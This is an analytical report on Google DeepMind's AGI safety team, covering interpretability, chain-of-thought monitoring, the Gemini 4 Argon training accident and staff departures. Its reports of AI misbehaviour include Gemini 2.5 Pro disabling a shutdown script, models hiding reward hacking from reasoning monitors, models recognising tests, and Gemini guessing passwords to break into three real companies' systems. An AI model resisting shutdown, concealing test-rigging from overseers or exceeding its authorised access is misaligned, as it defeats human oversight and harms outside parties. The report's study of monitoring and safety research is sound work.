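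The simple baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained the classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's internal activity on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

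The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. A classifier using a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 latents it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

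Another test suggested that this was because the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for recognizing new attacks. The researchers trained one linear probe on the model's original activity and another on the autoencoder's copy of it. The second probe scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. A probe that scores 0.95 ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 at 0.999.

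The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because one helped the researchers correct a flaw in the training data, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

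### The reasons for cutting back

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result wouldn't have been enough to change their research priorities. They were also influenced by disappointing results elsewhere on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering model behavior. They argued that if autoencoders were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

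These other results were not all independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on the March study and were also two of the five researchers on Kantamneni's paper. But they had spent a year on the technique, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative answer. A post about that paper, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked promising until the researchers built a strong, simple alternative. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote.

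The team later decided that it had measured the wrong thing. It had spent months making the autoencoders' copies more accurate without learning much about what the autoencoders were good for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this criticism. In a test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

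ASAT reduced its work on autoencoders but did not abandon it. It released Gemma Scope 2 for a newer family of open models, and it still thinks autoencoders are good at finding things nobody knew to look for. Somebody who already knows what to look for, such as harmful intent, can collect examples and train a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Position*, and think it explains why some studies of autoencoders succeed while others fail.

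### The pragmatic program

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, once hoped to fully understand how neural networks think. Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version of that hope "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out an alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Researchers following this approach choose a problem that has to be solved for AGI to go well, then find a related task they can measure on current models. They try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. For exploratory projects, the team aims to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working.

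In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion about which instruction took priority. They did so by reading the model's reasoning, without needing to look inside the network. When they stated that the shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

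The explanation fits Gemini better than it fits some other models. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team couldn't examine those models and could only guess that they treated the script as another coding puzzle.

Its main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in a set of tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition with a steering vector, and misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

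*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers across the field were doing pragmatic interpretability, the approach Nanda's team took.

### The case against the retreat

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that a method nobody understands can stop working without warning, which is especially dangerous because AGI will probably look very different from current models. Understanding why a method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail.

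Gao also disputed the idea that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behavior using more than two dozen of a model's components, each containing 64 channels. Gao's team could explain behaviors of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new, more interpretable models from scratch, which Gao admitted made the comparison harder. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail in an AI system.

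A commenter on the team's post objected to how the team chose projects. The commenter argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their work would be useful for. Nanda's team conceded that this might be true and that its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to do. It still thought the field did too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

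The interpretability company Goodfire also remains confident that researchers can make the most advanced systems understandable. It has a commercial interest in that being true, though it is presumably in the business because it believes this.

Gao gives good reasons for somebody to pursue full understanding, but weaker reasons for ASAT to do so. Researchers can do much of that work on small models outside a large company, whereas few people outside Google can investigate a strange decision by Gemini. Nanda's team also accepts that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. The risk is that other groups will follow the team's example, since it helped make sparse autoencoders popular.

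### The six goals for 2025

In its February 2025 recruitment notice, Google DeepMind's safety team listed six things it hoped to accomplish by the end of the year. Shah guessed that the team would achieve four or five "in spirit". Public evidence is enough to judge some of the six.

| Goal | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a roadmap for AGI safety | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Met |
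| Develop protections against misuse and sketch a safety case based on them | Weapons safeguards in place by November 2025; the team's 2026 summary mentions no sketch | Partly met; safety case unknown |
| Develop more tests of abilities such as stealth, and monitors for deceptive alignment, and sketch a safety case based on monitoring | Tests used on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025; a monitor of written reasoning described that December | Largely met; safety case unknown |
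| Study how written reasoning helps with monitoring and how that could break down | Several papers in 2025 | Met |
| Show that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task | No experiments published by July 2026 | Probably missed |
| Have protections based on a model's internals ready to deploy, and better or cheaper than the alternatives | Probes for cyberattacks, in a 2026 paper | Probably met; exact date unknown |

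The dates for the first, third and fourth goals are fairly secure, because the same 2025 review lists the roadmap, the stealth tests and papers on written reasoning among the team's work. The probes are harder to date. The paper on them came out after the deadline, but its findings had already informed what Google deployed, so the team may well have had the probes ready in time.

The team met five goals, the top of Shah's range, if doing most of a goal counts as meeting it. The total falls to three if the two goals involving safety cases required the team to produce them, since it produced neither. Shah had said he would ignore minor deviations, but a safety case is not a minor part of either goal. The team most clearly met goals that it could meet by publishing a document or studying a question. The goal it most likely missed was the one on debate, which required debate to outperform something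 else.

### Three explanations for the change

Shah and Farquhar mostly attribute the change to better AI, which was one of their reasons for Deep Alignment. They turned to experiments on monitoring because it seemed plausible that Google would soon need monitoring. Nanda's team wrote that models had begun to show behavior worth investigating, such as recognizing tests and gaming their rewards. Better models may also have made colleagues more willing to help. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, and all but about one named an improvement in AI capabilities.

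Poor research results explain the retreat from sparse autoencoders better than the arrival of stronger models does, since the linear probe beat them on a model that was already small by 2025 standards. But results can't explain the whole change, because the team put more effort into debate even though it had also done badly in experiments. The team probably did this because it thought it knew how to fix debate and still had few other ideas for overseeing superhuman systems.

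Product pressure is the most cynical explanation for the change and the hardest to test. Nanda's team raised this possibility itself, and said it had "a lot of autonomy" and wasn't trying to prove itself useful to Google, though it could hardly have said otherwise in public. The timing gives the team's answer some support, because Shah had announced the turn to monitoring before reports of Brin's memo appeared in late February 2025. People outside AI companies had also been recommending a more practical approach, and Gao defended the ambitious approach while working at OpenAI, which also sells products.

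Pressure can also affect which projects people choose, without any manager giving an order. Members of ASAT still mostly choose their own projects, but they have to persuade Shah. He guessed that his views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called this a "completely made up number". He used to think the team should work on whatever was most important. By February 2025 he preferred research that Google would eventually use, or that only a leading laboratory could do. He had good reasons for the change, but it would also have suited a product manager.

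Experimental results probably explain most of the change in interpretability, and more capable models probably explain most of the growth in monitoring. Product pressure may have had more influence on Deep Alignment, because that group needs the product teams' agreement to get anything into Gemini, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Looking further ahead than rivals

Farquhar and Shah still say that ASAT pays more attention to future systems than the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI do, and give debate, MONA and honeypot evaluations as examples. They write that the team's research tends to start from arguments about future capabilities and risks, because they expect that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to dangerous future ones. The team usually targets AI of roughly human intelligence that could greatly speed up progress, rather than superintelligence.

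They admit that this focus has probably made the team late to some useful work on current models. Their example is research inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one as the assistant. This is a real concession for a recruitment notice, though the fault would also appeal to the applicants they wanted.

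The comparison with rivals relies on the team's own impression of them. Gao's argument for full understanding is based on AI that doesn't exist yet, so at least one researcher at OpenAI was looking well ahead. ASAT's best evidence would be its debate experiments, which nobody outside can read. Its plans are more persuasive, because in July 2026 the team intended to work more on systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, even though it expected to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice.

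## Gemini 4 Argon and the rule against penalizing written reasoning

ASAT expects that people will eventually be unable to follow how AI systems reason, and much of its recent work has gone into delaying that. A chain of thought is useful for safety because a person or another program can read it and notice a model planning to cheat, but this only works while the text reflects what the model is doing. Many safety researchers therefore think developers shouldn't punish a model for what it writes there, and Google now follows this rule in training. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule in one training run, and it published the effect on the model.

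### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

Shah and Farquhar recall that when ASAT started experimenting with monitoring, most people they heard from thought the chain of thought was too unfaithful to be useful. An unfaithful chain of thought doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar agreed that this was common, but mainly on easy tasks. For example, a model that can add two small numbers without writing anything down may give an explanation it didn't use to get the answer.

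Hard tasks are different because of how transformers work. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the top can get back to the bottom only as text the model has written. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can then do 60 steps in a row without writing. If a problem takes 600 steps, each depending on the last, the model has to write text and read it back at least nine times, and a monitor can read that text too.

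Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that the most severe harms usually require advanced capabilities, so a model able to cause them would probably be planning and reasoning at length. A monitor would then have reasoning to read in the cases that matter most. The paper's coauthors included Dragan, Legg, Dafoe and Krakovna from Google DeepMind, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

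Google DeepMind researchers tested the argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They made misbehavior difficult enough that a model had to reason in writing to manage it, then checked whether a monitor could catch it. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the main result was that sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. This result supports monitoring for hard tasks but gives no assurance about harmful things a model can do without much thought.

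The argument also shows only that the information must be in the text. People can understand it because models learned to write from human language, and that could change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an easy way to watch for this by having a language model grade transcripts for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). According to the paper, the ways developers could lose readable reasoning include changes to training rewards and the use of latent reasoning, in which a model feeds numbers back into itself instead of words.

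ASAT has a measure called opaque serial depth for new designs of this kind. It is roughly the longest run of dependent steps a model can do without writing anything readable, which would be 60 in the example above. The team applied the idea to DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another.

Even without a new design, the argument applies to fewer tasks as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind and others as evidence that this improvement is already casting doubt on the future of monitoring.

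### How a penalty can teach a model to hide things

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. When the model describes the shortcut in its chain of thought, developers may be tempted to have a monitor look for such descriptions and deduct points for them.

Suppose a model passes a coding task 50% of the time if it works honestly and 90% if it rigs the tests. It gets one point for passing, and its developer deducts half a point whenever its written reasoning mentions rigging.

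| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rigs the tests and says so | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rigs the tests and says nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model gains nothing by keeping quiet unless the penalty applies. The penalty makes rigging the tests silently the best choice and rigging them openly the worst, so training can push the model toward silence. The developer then sees fewer admissions and may conclude that the problem is going away.

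The example assumes that the model can rig the tests just as well without writing about it. If a shortcut were difficult enough, the model would need to work it out in writing and would earn less reward if it didn't. But many shortcuts are attractive because they are easy, so a penalty is likely to hide the ones a model can take without written reasoning.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers should train on the final output and never on the reasoning, because the reasoning is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. He was writing about OpenAI research in which models under enough pressure learned to hide their intent.

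A rule against ever penalizing written reasoning may be too strong. ASAT has developed a framework for deciding when developers can train on a chain of thought without much risk to its legibility. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable made their reasoning more useful to a monitor, including in models whose reasoning had deteriorated. The paper leaves open how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. The case is much stronger for a narrower rule that developers shouldn't punish a model for admitting to something.

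### The accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa gave the example on 13 October 2026, the day Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google estimated the effect of training on the chain of thought from a run that didn't produce Gemini 4 Argon. In a passage of its longer safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Google describes the run as "an existing small training run, not part of any production model". Google therefore analyzed a mistake after the fact and hadn't planned the run as an experiment.

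During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have missed that increase and thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures a fall in the words Google was counting, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly took. As a rough check, suppose the 26% increase in telltale features means 26% more hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from about 89 to about 80. On those assumptions, the model still admitted to most of its hacks but used far fewer of the counted words. A monitor that searched for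 those words would have deteriorated faster than one that read the whole text.

Google also had a comparable run from after it "removed" what the report calls thought visibility. The phrase suggests that whatever was grading the model had been able to see its thoughts, and that Google fixed the error by hiding them. In the later run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, though it rests on only two runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, because reinforcement learning can teach a model more shortcuts over time even without one.

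It is unclear who found the mistake or how long it had gone unnoticed. Both details matter for judging how seriously Google takes the rule. Somebody was enforcing it if a routine check caught the penalty within a day, but not if an analyst came across the penalty months later while looking for data for a report.

Such a mistake can also affect later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about similar accidents at a rival, warns that a later model could partly inherit hidden thinking if developers use an affected model to start off the later model's chain of thought. This is a realistic danger at Google, whose researchers found that new models pick up habits from the older models that write their training examples. Keeping the run out of production models avoids the problem, as long as nobody reused the affected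 model's answers.

### From a research norm to a training rule

Google had already reported in November 2025 that it computed nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's rewards without looking at the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa used the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes there. Alignment researchers' advice had come to limit what the people who train Gemini could do. That is a stronger sign of standing than a published paper, and it concerns misalignment, whereas the probes Google deployed were for misuse.

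Dragan probably made this easier, because she had signed the position paper and was helping to run post-training, where engineers would have to follow the rule. Her name on the safety post shows that she was still speaking for the company on safety in October 2026, whether or not she still held her earlier job.

Shah and Farquhar think their team's work "meaningfully moved the field" toward treating the chain of thought as worth preserving, and that the industry has reached a tentative consensus. Opinion has changed, but it is hard to establish how much of the change is due to their team. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same position paper, and OpenAI had its own evidence that models learn to hide their intent. Google might well have adopted the rule even if ASAT had never worked on the subject.

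The rule is also fairly easy to accept, since a manager who understands that a penalty hides cheating without stopping it gives up very little by not using one. Latent reasoning would be a harder test of ASAT's influence. If Google found a design that made Gemini much more capable but left no reasoning for people to read, ASAT could measure the loss and advise against using the design, but it could not forbid it. The team seems to recognize this, since it is preparing to rely on AI control if readable reasoning disappears.

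The rule also doesn't take away a model's ability to hide its reasoning. Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, and that Gemini models generally did better on it than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet. A high score is bad because a model that can easily change what it writes needs only a small incentive to do so. This makes accidental penalties more worrying at Google than at a company whose models lack this skill.

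Google deserves some credit for publishing the result, since it could have fixed the penalty and said nothing. Other developers can now cite a measured example when a colleague suggests penalizing bad thoughts. But Google risked little by disclosing the mistake, because it affected no product and the result supported a policy that Google already had.

### Other findings about Gemini 4 Argon

Dragan and Popa reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to tempt it to do so. They also reported that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, so the behavior in the accidental run can also occur when training a flagship model.

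The clean result on sabotage would mean little if Argon behaved well because it recognized the test. Earlier Gemini models provide some evidence against this. Shah and Farquhar report that these models sometimes behaved worse when they recognized an evaluation, because they took it to be a test of strategic skill. If Argon shares that tendency, recognizing the tests would have made sabotage more likely, and the result is more reassuring than it looks. But Argon may respond differently, and ASAT doubts that its honeypot evaluations would catch a very competent schemer.

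In the longer report, Google also considered whether the model recognized its weapons tests or deliberately did badly on them. Without this check, a model that hid its abilities could be wrongly rated below a critical capability level.

The report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The finding matters for alignment because Google's framework ties its most serious misalignment concerns to models that can speed up AI research. Outsiders have very little to check the finding against, since it concerns Google's own workplace.

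Google wrote much more than before about the risk of losing control of a model. The chapter on it takes up at least 29 pages, more than the entire report on Gemini 3 Pro. It includes an overall assessment of the risk and a separate discussion of the assumptions behind that assessment. The report also describes, under the heading of AI control, how Google monitors its models. ASAT helped to build up that research area.

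### The intrusions of May 2026

Less than a month before the Argon release, Google confirmed a more serious failure, in which Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Irregular, an independent security firm, was running the test, a capture-the-flag exercise in which the player tries to break into practice systems. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration on the testing partner's side.

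In *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), The Straits Times carried an account from Google's vice-president of security engineering that Gemini found public information online and guessed the credentials for three websites it took to be part of the test. In one case it kept guessing passwords until it got in. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information from the systems and that the details pointed to human error.

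The press accounts refer to "Gemini" or "Gemini models" without establishing which version was responsible. There is no good reason to assume it was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google didn't announce until 30 September.

Human error explains how Gemini reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain why the model then broke into websites without establishing that they belonged to the exercise. A human tester who guessed a stranger's password could partly blame the instructions, but most clients would also expect the tester to check. If Google's account is right, though, the model was doing roughly what it had been told to do, but in the wrong place, and wasn't scheming.

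Reading the model's chain of thought might not have helped much. Guessing a password takes little planning, so the model might not have needed to write its reasoning down. Even if it had, a monitor looking for bad intentions might have found only an attempt to complete a test. A simple program that blocked any address outside the exercise would have been more reliable, which supports the kind of control measures ASAT now expects to need.

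It is also unclear whether ASAT helped investigate. In research it calls model forensics, the team studies whether suspicious behavior comes from bad intent or from something more innocent, such as confusing instructions. The intrusions were an obvious case for this research. But a security executive gave the public explanation, and Shah and Farquhar's summary of their team's work, published two months after the intrusions, doesn't mention them. Shah and Farquhar may not have been free to do so, since Google had not yet made the intrusions public.

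TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complained that Google had kept quiet for months. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents over the summer. Google may have had reasons to wait, such as protecting the companies affected. Still, it volunteered the training error, which had harmed nobody outside the company, but confirmed the intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September.

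## Departures, dissent and the change of leadership in 2026

Geoffrey Irving, who had led the Scalable Alignment team, left Google DeepMind within about a year of the merger. He became research director of the British government's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and later its chief scientist.

Irving has not publicly blamed a dispute for his move, which is easy to explain without one. The institute needed people who knew how companies build and test their models, and few in Britain knew more about this than he did. He also kept some influence over Google, since the institute later tested Gemini models. People change jobs for money, family or boredom, so a departure alone is weak evidence of how a company treats its alignment researchers.

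### Two resignations in 2026

Alex Turner, who had worked with Mark Kurzeja on the steering vectors for Gemini 1.5, resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on the safety staff and explained his reasons at length. He resigned over Google's agreement in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, which Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

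Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes months of trying to stop Google from signing. He made his case over lunch to Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist, whose support he hoped to win. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on military use, and senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in. When people stopped replying, Turner decided to message the chief executive. He also wrote a framework that, he says, nobody evaluated.

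Turner objected to what the government might do with a model that worked exactly as intended. His dispute with Google wasn't about alignment, so his resignation doesn't show that the company ignored research on misalignment. It does show the limits of informal influence there, since he could get lunch with one of Google's most senior scientists and still not get a decision on his proposal. Shah had described a route for objections to a launch, from himself to Dragan and upwards, but Turner was objecting to a contract and seems to have had to find his own way. This is only Turner's account, and managers may have considered his arguments and rejected them without telling him.

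Josh Engels left ASAT in September 2026. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in *'ഭീഷണി വളരെ വലുത്'* ("The threat is very great", 2026) that he resigned over extreme risks from AI. It linked his departure to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Two days earlier, Fraga (2026) had reported in *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança e alerta para riscos* that a member of the safety team was leaving with a warning about the next five years. This was almost certainly Engels.

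Engels's resignation is more relevant than Turner's because it concerned the risks ASAT exists to reduce. Engels also co-wrote the paper on probes, whose findings Google had used in Gemini, so he can't have left because the company never used his work.

Someone who resigns over AI risk may think their employer is careless, which would be strong evidence about Google, or only that they can do more about the danger elsewhere. They could leave for the second reason even if the company treated its safety team well, because they thought what it was building was too dangerous. The press reports support the general worry about AI much better than any specific complaint about Google DeepMind.

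Neither case is much evidence of how many people leave. If ASAT averaged 35 members and lost one in ten each year, about 12 would have left between the merger and the autumn of 2026. The press has covered only a few departures, and these are probably unrepresentative, because researchers who quit in protest are more likely to make the news than those who quit for a better salary.

Google DeepMind was also losing people outside alignment research. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. An alignment researcher who left that summer might have had the same reasons as people who left other teams.

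### Protests over military contracts

Turner's objection was part of a longer dispute inside Google over military work. In 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, as TIME reported that August. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, later signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal.

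Some of the London staff began campaigning for a union in May 2026. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, and said it would negotiate in good faith. Resignations continued into the autumn. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

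The protesters object to some of Gemini's users and to what those users intend to do with it. Even a perfectly aligned Gemini could help an army do everything the protesters fear. The protests are therefore better evidence of whether Google's leaders give way to organized staff, which they did not do on the Pentagon deal at least, than of the standing of alignment research.

### The right-to-warn letter

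In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies have little obligation to share what they know about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements silence the people best placed to speak. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal acts, but much of what worried the signatories was legal.

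The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money a former employee had earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would support a culture of open criticism. They would not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

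Eleven signatories had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Neel Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had previously worked at Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, who had already left Google DeepMind. Nanda said at the time that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust.

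By signing, he was therefore asking for protection in case he ever needed it, not making an accusation. His case also shows that a senior member of ASAT could sign a public demand on his employer in 2024 and keep his job, since he was still leading interpretability research there in late 2025.

The small number of signatories from Google is hard to interpret. OpenAI's staff had a specific grievance that spring, because the company had asked departing colleagues to agree not to criticize it and they risked losing their shares if they refused. ASAT may also attract people who are less inclined to campaign. Farquhar and Shah list "prefer knowledge over advocacy" as one of the team's distinguishing features and say they want applicants who like that approach. They see their job mainly as developing better techniques and producing evidence to settle factual disagreements. They also write that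 any member can object to a project and get a hearing, which is useful within the team but doesn't address complaints about Google.

### Limits on publishing and changing jobs

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. The lab could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. According to three former researchers, the company was most reluctant to share work that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

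One current employee said the laboratory had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it gave affected developers time to fix flaws before it published. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

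If the employee was right, safety work was therefore affected, but that part of the article relies on one unnamed person and concerns product comparisons, which are a small part of what ASAT does. The team published its long plan for AGI safety the day after the article appeared. In March it had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, and later that year Nanda's team described how Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a shutdown script. Google allowed both to be published, though the first was slightly embarrassing for the team and the second for the product.

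Alignment papers are probably easier to get approved for publication than most because they seldom reveal how to build a better model. That may be changing as ASAT's work moves into Gemini's training, where a good safety method could involve trade secrets. Published papers are an unreliable guide to how much is blocked, since blocked papers don't appear in the public record.

A company that wanted to avoid awkward findings about a model could delay them until it replaced the model, rather than suppress them permanently. Gemini 3 Pro came out about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. If researchers had finished a study of 2.5 Pro two months after its launch and Google had then held the paper for six months, outsiders would have read about any weakness just as Google was replacing the model. There is no evidence that this happened to a safety paper.

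That same month Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses on some of its British staff. The clauses kept people from joining a rival for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while Google continued paying them. Google said that its contracts met market standards and that it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California, where many of the laboratory's other researchers work, generally does not enforce such clauses.

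It is unclear whether Google applied noncompete clauses to alignment researchers. If it did, a member of ASAT in London who wanted to join Anthropic might have had to wait a year, while a colleague in San Francisco could start at once. A year is a long time for someone who thinks the most important decisions about AI are only a few years away. The clauses would be less of an obstacle to joining a government institute or a charity, because neither competes with Google, so they could affect where safety researchers go as well as when.

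By November 2026, London staff were also growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say in public about AI, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Because of these limits, current employees' silence is poor evidence that they are content. Turner had criticized the company in detail after leaving, so the limits didn't stop every former employee from speaking.

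### The change of leadership

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running the laboratory and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Google did not appoint another chief executive of the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, responsible for Gemini, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

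Dean's departure became public the same day. After 27 years at Google, he was leaving with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet invested in the company. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Google says Hassabis moved because he wanted more time for the larger questions about AGI. Pichai wrote to staff that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. In July Hassabis had proposed an American-led self-regulatory body for the AI industry, modeled on FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. Zhao, in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind*, a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, quotes Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, as saying that Hassabis had been acting as a statesman for some time and that the change only made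 this official.

Others blame Google's trouble keeping up with its rivals. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and three engineers at the laboratory told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. One of them said that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a large reorganization. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) placed the change in the context of Sergey Brin's efforts to motivate the staff, as he had done after ChatGPT came out.

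Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, offered a third explanation. He told The Verge that the Pentagon deal might have contributed to both Hassabis's move and Dean's exit.

For Hassabis, the first two explanations fit together well. *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Semafor report that he had been handing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu for a year. The handover began before the missed deadlines, so the delays can't have started it, though they may have determined when Google made it official. It also began before the Pentagon deal. According to Turner, Hassabis insisted after Google signed the deal that its AI principles "haven't changed", which would be an unexpected thing to say if he were about to step down over them.

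Johnston's idea is more plausible for Dean, who had signed the brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan reported that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He could have been thinking of military contracts, but a founder of a research company has many other reasons to want that freedom.

### London and California

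Three engineers told Nolan that the change shifted power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They also thought the laboratory would lose some independence without its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

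Both descriptions can be true, since one is mostly about where people work and the other about who decides. The engineers have the stronger case about who decides. Constantin reported that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View within the past year and that oversight of Gemini had moved with him. Hassabis kept his London office but gave up control of the model.

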